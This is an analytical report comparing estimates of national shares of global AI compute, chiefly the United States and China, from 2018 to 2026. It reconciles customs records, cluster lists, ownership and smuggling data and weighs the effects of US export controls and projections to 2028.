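Roughly 0.85 million H100e, or more than 2 percentage points of China's share, remain unexplained. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would explain most of this gap, but only if the customs figure for China includes Hong Kong and the chips arrived before July. Smuggling may also have sped up, or the smaller Chinese designers may have grown quickly. The conversion from import values to computing power may also overstate the quality of the chips China received.

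### From 10 to 15 percent

Estimates based on customs records differ from those based on known clusters in precision, date and sample. Each difference could explain a good part of the gap.

Numerical precision could explain the whole difference. The 15 percent is a share of 16-bit performance. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the same list gives China 110,000 out of about 1.06 million, or 10 percent, if clusters in the countries without a published total resemble the European ones. But many Chinese entries may have a low H100e figure only because nobody recorded their 8-bit speed. If Chinese clusters gained as much from 8-bit arithmetic as American ones do, China's share would stay near 16 percent. The change of unit therefore accounts for between 0 and 5 percentage points, and researchers would need to know the chips in each Chinese cluster to narrow that range.

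The date matters because China's share was higher in March 2025 than at the end of the year. By March, Chinese buyers had already received nearly all of their legal Nvidia chips, about 400,000 H100e. Huawei had perhaps added 290,000 and smugglers 280,000, if a quarter of their 2025 volumes had arrived by then. The world total was about 8 million H100e if it was growing 3.3-fold a year, the average rate since 2022 (Emberson), or about 10 million if it was growing 2.5-fold, the rate for sales since 2024 (You). China's share on this count was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the same categories at the end of the year.

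Epoch AI's later figures for the sample's coverage are 15 percent for major American companies and 20 percent for China. Dividing the recorded totals by those rates, and using the American rate for everyone else, lowers China's share from 15 to about 12 percent.

Applying all three corrections at full strength would lower the cluster list's figure to 6 or 7 percent, well below the customs figure it is supposed to match. At least one correction must therefore be smaller than it looks, or another must raise the figure. Accounting for H20s and H800s, which are almost entirely missing from the list, would raise it, unless those chips are already included in the Chinese entries that don't name a chip.

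Tao quotes the 15 percent next to China's official total of 788 EFLOPS, or 797,000 H100e, for June 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the official total was 15 percent of the world's compute, the world had only 5.3 million H100e in June, and that would have had to almost quadruple by December to reach 20 million. If the world's compute grew at Emberson's rate, the official total was about 7 percent of it in June. Either the government missed about half of the country's AI chips or the cluster list exaggerated China's share, or both.

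ChinaTalk's estimate of 14 percent matches the cluster list only by coincidence. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is outside China, and excluding it lowers the share to 9 percent.

### From 15 to 21 percent

Wu's 21 percent probably includes ordinary servers, and the shares in the table allow a rough test of that. If $a$ is a country's share of AI compute, $g$ its share of ordinary servers and $s$ its share of everything, then the part of the world's computing capacity that consists of ordinary servers is

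$$w = \frac{s - a}{g - a}$$

There is only one world total, so the Chinese and American figures should give the same $w$. CAICT's 2021 figures for $g$ are 26 percent for China and 37 percent for the United States.

| AI shares used for $a$ | $w$ from China's 21% | $w$ from the US 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster list (China 15%, US 75%) | 55% | 76% |
| Customs records (China 10%, US 72%) | 69% | 74% |

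The customs shares are much more consistent. If Wu did count ordinary servers, his 21 percent is better understood as a mix of a 10 percent share of AI compute and a larger share of ordinary servers, and the 15 percent is not an intermediate step between the 10 and 21 percent figures.

This evidence is weak because the server shares are five years old and such a large portion for ordinary servers doesn't match China's own statistics. Without a definition from Wu, the whole gap between 15 and 21 percent remains unexplained.

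### The United States, from 46 to 78 percent

For the United States, Wu's figure of 46 percent is 26 points below the 72 percent in the customs records. Ordinary servers are again the likely reason for the gap, though the same doubts apply.

The 3-point difference between the 72 percent estimate and the cluster list's 75 percent is too small for either method to measure. Epoch AI warns that a country's share in the list could be off by 5 points or more.

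The 78 percent figure comes from the same customs records as the 72 percent figure, but it is the American share of only the chips acquired in the first half of 2026, not of the world's total compute.

The American share is even higher, at 79 to 85 percent, when chips are counted by owner, because American companies have many chips abroad. 何 also gives an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of "frontier" AI capacity at the end of 2025. This is probably the cluster list's share with the wrong date, since the list's last breakdown by country is for May 2025.

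The disagreement looks larger in ratios than in percentages. The American lead over China is 5 to 1 on the cluster list, 7 to 1 in the customs records, 8 to 1 by user and 14 or 15 to 1 by owner before adding smuggled chips. Tao also cites a figure from the think tank RAND of up to 10 to 1 for high-performance clusters. Nearly all of this variation comes from China's share, which is the smaller number and the denominator of the ratio.

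### Definitions and evidence

Some of these differences would remain even with perfect information, because the estimates measure different things. They may assign compute by owner or by location, measure the existing stock or the amount added over a period, and count only AI chips or all servers. Given the right data, a researcher can convert one measure into another. The conversion is simplest for the American shares of 72 and 78 percent, because it requires only the size of the half-year's purchases relative to the total.

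Other differences would remain even if every estimate used the same definitions, because it is uncertain how many chips smugglers brought into China and how much of China's compute the cluster list has found. Depending on the list's coverage, China has anywhere from 9 to 29 percent of the combined Chinese and American compute.

Rented compute is another reason the estimates differ. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese rentals at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, which accounts for 3 to 9 percentage points of China's share when compute is counted by user. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace researchers found much less information about Chinese rentals inside the United States than about those in Southeast Asia, so the true figure could fall outside ChinaTalk's range.

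In practice the two kinds are hard to separate, because many conversions need data that nobody has. Converting 16-bit to 8-bit performance is simple arithmetic if a cluster's chips are known, but guesswork for a Chinese cluster if only its total speed is known. Converting from owners to locations would require a list of where each company keeps its chips, which Epoch AI's ownership data don't include.

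Customs records may already include some smuggled chips, such as those in the servers that Juniewicz found in China's import statistics but not in Malaysia's export statistics. Adding the full smuggling estimate to a share based on customs records would count any such chips twice.

### How many independent estimates are there?

Epoch AI published or helped to produce five of the twelve estimates in the table, and several others reuse its data, so fewer than twelve are independent.

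Several of the published figures come, or appear to come, from the cluster list. They include the Federal Reserve's numbers, the White House's 74 percent, the ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second, and the statement in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters are in the United States. Agreement among these figures therefore adds no evidence that they are correct.

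A second group of estimates depends on the chip sales data from You and colleagues. The ownership shares, the smuggling share and ChinaTalk's share all use the 20 million H100e from that data as the world total. The chip users data and Europe 2031's figure of 11 percent for China are also based on the sales data.

ChinaTalk takes its world total from Epoch AI, along with its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips. The two sources are therefore likely to agree about those chips, which make up 64 percent of the compute ChinaTalk places inside China. ChinaTalk's independent estimates are mainly of rented compute, chips from smaller Chinese designers, and smuggling in 2025.

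The smuggling estimates overlap similarly, since both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk build on the earlier CNAS model. Epoch AI also received feedback on its smuggling study from Pilz, Zakaria of ChinaTalk, and Grunewald and Fist, who built the CNAS model. This feedback probably caught mistakes, but it also makes the groups less likely to make different assumptions.

Estimates that share an input also share its errors. If the world total were 20 percent too high, the true ownership share would be 6.6 percent instead of 5.5, and the share including smuggled chips would be 10.6 percent instead of 8.9. ChinaTalk's 14 percent would become 17. All the figures would be too low by the same factor, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Epoch AI similarly warns that the error ranges for companies are correlated because they all include the uncertainty in total chip sales.

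The customs records are a better check because governments collect them for their own purposes, and they don't depend on which clusters the press has covered or how Nvidia groups its customers. But they aren't fully independent. Juniewicz worked on both the customs explorer and the smuggling study. The explorer also relies on other sources to estimate China's own chip production, and if those include Epoch AI's figures for Huawei, an error in them would affect both the customs share and the ownership share.

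China's official total is the estimate most independent of the others. It was 1.61 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 1.97 million from adding up Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's chip counts. Chinese officials and American researchers had different information and different motives, so their agreement to within about 20 percent is some evidence for both figures. But the official total had doubled in the preceding half-year, faster than known chip supplies can explain, and a comparison made in June 2025 would have shown much weaker agreement. Converting the official total into a share also requires a world total, which again comes from Epoch AI.

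The US share is about three quarters whether it is estimated from the cluster list or the customs records, which are largely independent. China's share is 15 percent based on the cluster list and 10 percent based on the customs records. The shares from Wu, CAICT and the IEA don't appear to rely on Epoch AI's data, but none of them describes AI compute in a way that can be compared with the other estimates.

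### Which estimate to use

| Question | Estimate | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the world's AI chips? | Customs records since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Where did new chips go in early 2026? | Customs records, first half of 2026 | 78% | not published |
| Whose companies own the chips? | Chip owners, with smuggled chips included | 79–85% | about 9% |
| Whose companies can run work on them? | Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk | about 73% | 9–14% |
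| How did large clusters spread before mid-2025? | Cluster list | 75% | 15% |
| How much computing of every kind does a country have? | CAICT, for 2021 | 34% | 33% |

The customs share, combined with the smuggling estimate, is the most direct measure of how export controls affect chips inside China. It is the wrong measure of whether Chinese developers can train competitive models, because it omits the compute they rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. Judging that requires a share that counts compute by who uses it, although the evidence for that share is the weakest.

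Questions about particular companies need different data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns it. Satellite estimates are usually the best available for a single site, and often the only ones.

The cluster list is still useful because it covers a longer period than the other datasets, but shares calculated from it shouldn't be used as current figures. Wu's 21 percent isn't useful until someone publishes the definition it is based on.

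None of the estimates measures inference capacity well. Counting chips in H100e understates how useful China's many H20s are for serving users, so 9 or 10 percent is too low as a guide to how many people Chinese AI services can reach. The size of the error depends on the total memory bandwidth of China's AI chips, which nobody has published.

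## How the shares moved from 2018 to 2026

No single series covers 2018 to 2026. The Top500 ranking covers the start of the period, the list of GPU clusters runs from 2019 to mid-2025, customs records begin in 2022, and the ownership data show changes only from 2024. These sources count different things, so joining their figures into one line would show changes that never happened. Changes within a series are more informative, and since 2022 most of them show the American share rising and China's falling.

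### The Top500 in 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the main public yardstick was the Top500, which ranks the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year. China had more machines on it, and the United States had more computing power:

| Top500 list | US systems | Chinese systems | US performance | Chinese performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 124 (25%) | 206 (41%) | 38.2% | 29.1% |
| November 2018 | 109 (22%) | 227 (45%) | 38% | 31% |
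| June 2019 | 116 (23%) | 219 (44%) | 38.4% | 29.9% |

In November 2018 the average American machine was about two and a half times as fast as the average Chinese one, but the two countries were fairly close in total performance.

The gap was much wider for AI hardware at almost the same date. Pilz and colleagues put the United States' share at about 70 percent and China's at about 20 percent at the start of 2019. The estimates differ partly because the Top500 measures speed with LINPACK, a test that solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers. AI chips get most of their advantage from 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and many Top500 machines had no AI chips. For example, Microsoft's Eagle is 1.3 times as fast as the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku on LINPACK but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no GPUs.

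Entry to the Top500 is also voluntary. Running LINPACK ties up a machine and its engineers when they could be doing paid work, so cloud companies have little reason to enter. US sanctions gave Chinese owners a stronger reason to stay away. According to Pilz and colleagues, the US government put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on a trade blacklist. China stopped submitting machines in 2022, so its later decline on the list is a very poor measure of what it has built.

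### Was China's 2022 peak real?

The cluster list has China's share doubling in three years and then falling by more than half:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | about 70% | about 20% |
| Start of 2022 | – | about 40% |
| March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |

Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise to 40 percent was a real trend or an artifact of limited data, but their figures allow some tests of this.

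The list recorded 18.8 EFLOPS of Chinese computing power at the end of 2021. If that was 40 percent of the total, the whole list came to about 47 EFLOPS, less than a quarter of what Colossus alone had in 2025. With so little on the list, one machine could make a big difference, and one of the Chinese machines was Sunway OceanLight, whose processors Pilz and colleagues hesitated to count as AI chips. It had 5.95 EFLOPS, almost a third of China's total. Without it, China's share would have been

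$$\frac{18.8 - 5.95}{47 - 5.95} \approx 31\%$$

One debatable entry accounts for 9 of the 40 percentage points. The remaining 31 percent is still well above the 20 percent recorded for 2019.

There is little sign that the researchers found an unusually large part of China's compute around 2021. Measured against IDC's national totals, their coverage stayed between 12 and 14 percent from 2020 to 2022, and the number of Chinese systems added to the list fell in 2021 and 2022. If the peak is an artifact, missing compute in other countries is the more likely cause. The list includes very few of Google's TPUs, for example, and nobody has a similar check on its coverage outside China. If the list captured 12 percent of Chinese compute but only 6 percent of everyone else's, China's true share was 25 percent.

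Two outside sources also suggest that China's share was high at the time, though neither is strong evidence. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, estimated that China had 45 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2021, but its shipment data may miss TPUs too. IDC's total for China grew 4.7-fold from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, it grew almost 16-fold in all, and China's share fell by a factor of more than three. On that assumption, IDC's total was equal to about 9 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and about 31 percent three years earlier. Assuming growth of 3.3-fold a year instead gives an implausible 93 percent for 2021. IDC probably counts some older or smaller hardware that the world total leaves out.

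The fall in China's share after 2022 is therefore better established than the rise before it. China probably had a larger share in early 2022, perhaps 25 to 35 percent, than it has now, but the 40 percent estimate depends too much on OceanLight and on the omission of American chips.

China's share could also fall quickly from its peak as new machines were added. By June 2022 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had started Frontier, a government supercomputer with 14.4 EFLOPS. Adding only Frontier to the list as it stood at the start of 2022 would have cut China's share from 40 to 31 percent. By March 2025 the list had grown to about 1,210 EFLOPS, and all the machines from the early 2022 list together made up at most 4 percent of it.

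### Imports since 2022

In the customs records, the American share of newly delivered compute rises from about 68 percent for 2022–2025 to the 78 percent that 何 reports for the first half of 2026. The earlier figure is a four-year average, so the share may have risen and fallen during that period.

Those 10 points came from China, from the rest of the world, or from both. If the rest of the world had kept a constant 18 percent, China's share of new compute would have had to fall from about 14 percent in 2022–2025 to about 4 percent in early 2026 to account for all 10 points. That is plausible, because half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, plus smuggling at the 2025 rate, comes to 0.68 million H100e, or 4.5 percent of the roughly 15 million that the world added in those six months.

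The 14 percent figure is harder to support, because known Chinese chips add up to only about 10 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. By that count, China lost 5 or 6 points and other countries lost the rest. The missing chips discussed earlier, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, could change this considerably if they arrived before July.

### Owners since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI starts the comparison in 2024 because its data on Google's TPUs begin in 2023. Leaving out older TPUs understates Google's holdings in early 2024, when old chips were a larger part of the total, so the true rise was probably a little less than 8 points.

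Chinese companies' compute holdings grew nearly fivefold, from about 244,000 H100e in early 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. These are Epoch AI figures that the *New York Times* published in July 2026, as relayed in *Weekly*, an issue of the Chip Briefing newsletter.

Whether and how much the share fell depends on how fast the rest of the world was buying. If the world stock grew to 20 million H100e at Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year, it was 2.5 million in early 2024; at You's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it was 4 million.

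| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 2.5–4 million | 20 million |
| Chinese owners, official purchases | 0.24 million | 1.16 million |
| **Share** | **6–10%** | **5.8%** |
| Chinese owners, with smuggled chips | 0.28 million | 1.80 million |
| **Share** | **7–11%** | **9%** |

(The last two rows use the yearly medians from Epoch AI's smuggling study and assume that a quarter of the 2024 chips had arrived by early 2024.)

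Epoch AI describes China's official share as having "decreased over time", and the table shows the same decline. The trend is much less clear when smuggled chips are included. According to Epoch AI's medians, the smuggled total tripled in 2025, as legal sales all but stopped. With smuggled chips, China's share may have fallen by 2 percentage points over this period or risen by 2. The ownership data leave out this growing part of China's supply, so the decline they show doesn't prove that China is falling behind.

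### How fast a share can change

When the world's stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, the chips that existed at the start make up only 30 percent of the total at the end. If $s_0$ is a country's share at the start, $f$ its share of the chips added during the year and $g$ the growth factor of the world's stock, its share at the end is

$$s_1 = \frac{s_0}{g} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right) f$$

Suppose the United States had 72 percent in mid-2026 and receives 78 percent of the new compute over the next 12 months. Its share becomes

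$$0.30 \times 72 + 0.70 \times 78 \approx 76\%$$

After a second year like that, the share would be above 77 percent, and it could never exceed 78 percent. The growth rate hardly affects the result. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates the latest annual growth in 8-bit compute at 2.6-fold, which would give a share of just under 76 percent. The formula assumes that nobody retires old chips. Retiring them would make the new ones count for even more.

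The same formula gives the hyperscalers about 72 or 73 percent of the compute added between early 2024 and the end of 2025. That is only slightly above their final share of 71 percent, because at least 80 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was less than two years old.

By this formula, if China had 10 percent of about 35 million H100e in mid-2026, it would need 10 percent of everything added over the following year to keep that share. That would be between 5.6 and 8 million H100e, depending on whether the world's stock grows 2.6-fold or 3.3-fold. Huawei's entire 2026 output is expected to equal 0.88 million H100e, and the H200 stockpile in Hong Kong another 0.6 million. Even if all those chips are used, China's share by location will fall in 2027 unless imports or smuggling increase enormously.

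China's position in inference may weaken faster. Li's figure of 4.6-fold annual growth is for agentic inference capacity, the ability to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. At that rate, last year's chips provide 22 percent of this year's capacity. The H20s that China bought in 2024 and early 2025 were good inference chips for their time, but their share of the world total is falling faster on this measure than in H100e.

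### A growing stock and a shrinking share

A country's share falls whenever its stock grows more slowly than the world's, however fast that is. This happened to China in three datasets:

| Series | Period | China's stock | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Start of 2022 to March 2025 | 18.8 to 190 EFLOPS | 40% to 15% |
| Epoch AI, official owners | Early 2024 to end of 2025 | 0.24 to 1.16 million H100e | 6–10% to 5.8% |
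| Federal Reserve | December 2024 to July 2025 | 349 to 359 EFLOPS | 23% to 18% |

In the first row, China's recorded computing power grew tenfold, while the world's grew about 26-fold. Only the Federal Reserve's figures show China's stock barely growing. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes the rapid expansion of 2024 to both China and the United States, and describes the United States as "surging higher" in the first half of 2025. It treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, so China's near standstill may only mean that fewer Chinese projects became public in those months.

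For some purposes, the amount of compute a country has matters more than its share of the world total. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given size doesn't depend on how many other countries have. A developer with five times as much compute as two years earlier can do things it couldn't do before, even if it has fallen further behind its competitors.

### What the export controls changed

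The main US measures, and what happened to China's supply after each, were:

| Date | US measure | China's supply afterward |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which covered those chips too | Nvidia switched to the H20 |
| December 2024 | More limits on chipmaking tools and memory | Huawei drew on stockpiled memory |
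| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Legal Nvidia sales largely stopped |
| Early 2026 | Rule allowing H200 sales under conditions | Most H200s stayed outside the mainland |
| November 2026 | Licenses for some overseas data centers serving Chinese companies | Too recent to tell |

China's share fell over the same years, but that alone doesn't show that the controls caused the fall. The fall on the cluster list probably began before the controls, since Frontier was running four months before the first measure. The October 2022 rules also had little direct effect on China's total in FLOP/s or H100e in their first year, because the A800 and H800 were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the chips they replaced. The cluster list shows China's computing power growing by only 21 percent in 2023, but IDC's total grew by 60 percent that year, so much of the apparent slowdown came from the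 list's falling coverage.

The effect of the switch to the H20 is easier to estimate. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought H100s or H200s instead of their 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100e. At $27,000 per chip, the same $18 billion would have bought about 670,000 H100e, and Chinese owners' official share at the end of 2025 would have been about 8 percent instead of 5.8. If they had spent much more and bought as many H100s as they did H20s, it would have been about 12 percent. Both figures assume that Nvidia's output was fixed, so the extra chips would have come from other customers. The October 2023 rules therefore probably lowered China's official share by between 2 and 6 percentage points, though smuggled chips made up for some of the loss.

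By comparison, the 2025 halt in H20 sales had a small direct effect on China's share. H20 sales had averaged about 15,000 H100e a month since early 2024. Eight more months at that rate would have added 120,000 H100e and raised China's share by 0.6 percentage points. According to Epoch AI, the halt led Huawei to overtake Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed. The halt may also have increased smuggling, which would have offset part of the loss.

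The permission to sell H200s to China has had even less effect so far, because the Chinese government hasn't allowed large-scale imports. If as many as ten Chinese companies each received the roughly 10,000 H200s that Crawford mentions, they would together have about 100,000 H100e, less than 0.2 percent of the world total expected at the end of 2026.

According to IFP, the US rule also requires agencies to assess whether a Chinese order would divert chips from US customers, and to deny the export if it would. Supply is tight enough for this requirement to matter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in March 2026 that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip generations through 2027 and still fall short of demand.

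American spending explains more of the gap than the controls do. The hyperscalers acquired roughly 12 million H100e between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Even in the larger of the two estimates above, in which China buys 1.5 million H100s instead of H20s, only about 1.3 million H100e would have moved to China. Without the controls, China would still have been far behind in 2025, although its companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, and no dataset can show how much more.

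### Europe, Japan and the Gulf

Europe and Japan lost ground mostly because they relied on public supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute of the leading company machines on the cluster list grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold. A country whose compute grew at the public rate while its rivals' grew at the company rate would have lost about 30 percent of its size relative to them each year, leaving it with an eighth of its original relative size after six years.

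Japan's case shows that the Top500 had become a misleading measure of AI compute. Japan's Fugaku ranked first on the Top500 from June 2020 until Frontier overtook it, but the leading machine on the cluster list in June 2020 was still Summit, an American system from 2018 with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By May 2025 Japan had 1.4 percent of the cluster list's computing power, and Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

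The Gulf states have barely appeared in the shares so far, despite announcing very large projects. The Saudi company Humain plans a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 45,000 H100e, equal to 0.2 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's cluster table lists the second phase at roughly 1.5 million H100e by 2030. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 300 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the second phase would be half a percent of that. Even the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with an estimated 20 million H100e in 2030, would be about 6 percent of the 2028 total.

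War has added to the uncertainty. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in an April 2026 newsletter that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout of AI compute but could disrupt investment from the Gulf.

### Projections to 2028 and beyond

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has projected that the United States will have 80 percent of the world's AI compute by 2028. If this means compute owned by American companies, they would only have to keep their share, which was already 79 to 85 percent at the end of 2025. If it means compute located in the United States, the share would have to rise from 72 percent in mid-2026. According to the stock-and-flow formula, the country would need 80 or 81 percent of all new compute to reach the target by the end of 2028, or 82 to 83 percent to reach it by the start of that year. It received 78 percent in the first half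 of 2026, so its share of new compute would have to rise slightly.

In the Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 paper, Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argue that democracies, as a group, have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. They support the paper with a model and a separate appendix on how long AI data centers take to build. Construction times are worth examining because the shares in 2028 depend almost entirely on who can buy, house and power chips that haven't been made yet. At recent growth rates, the chips behind the May 2025 cluster share that the paper cites will be only 1 to 4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2028.

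Pilz and colleagues expected in 2025 that the United States would lead for at least another six years. They based this on its strength in AI development and cloud computing, its control over key parts of the chip supply chain, and stated government policy. They saw electricity as the main obstacle. If past trends continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and companies might have to spread their training over several sites. Those sites would not all have to be in the United States. Under the plans that the Federal Reserve charted through 2030, the country stays in the lead, but capacity also grows notably in Asia and the Middle East.

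The most specific forecast for China is Epoch AI's for Huawei, whose output of AI compute it expects to fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60 percent of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI, so Huawei's share of the new supply would fall from about 2.4 percent to 0.6 percent. If China received only domestic chips from mid-2026 on, and all its designers together supplied 2 percent of the world's new compute, its share by location would drop from 10 percent to below 3 percent by the end of 2028. Wu Hequan's forecast is much higher, at 30 percent by 2030, but it probably includes ordinary servers.

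China is unlikely to be limited to its own chips, since legal imports and smuggling both continue and its companies can also rent compute abroad. How much they get will depend partly on the US and Chinese governments. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls on chips and compute, and calls a middle path more likely than either. If Beijing cleared the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China would gain about one percentage point of the world's compute in use, but at recent growth rates that gain would shrink to less than half a point within a year.
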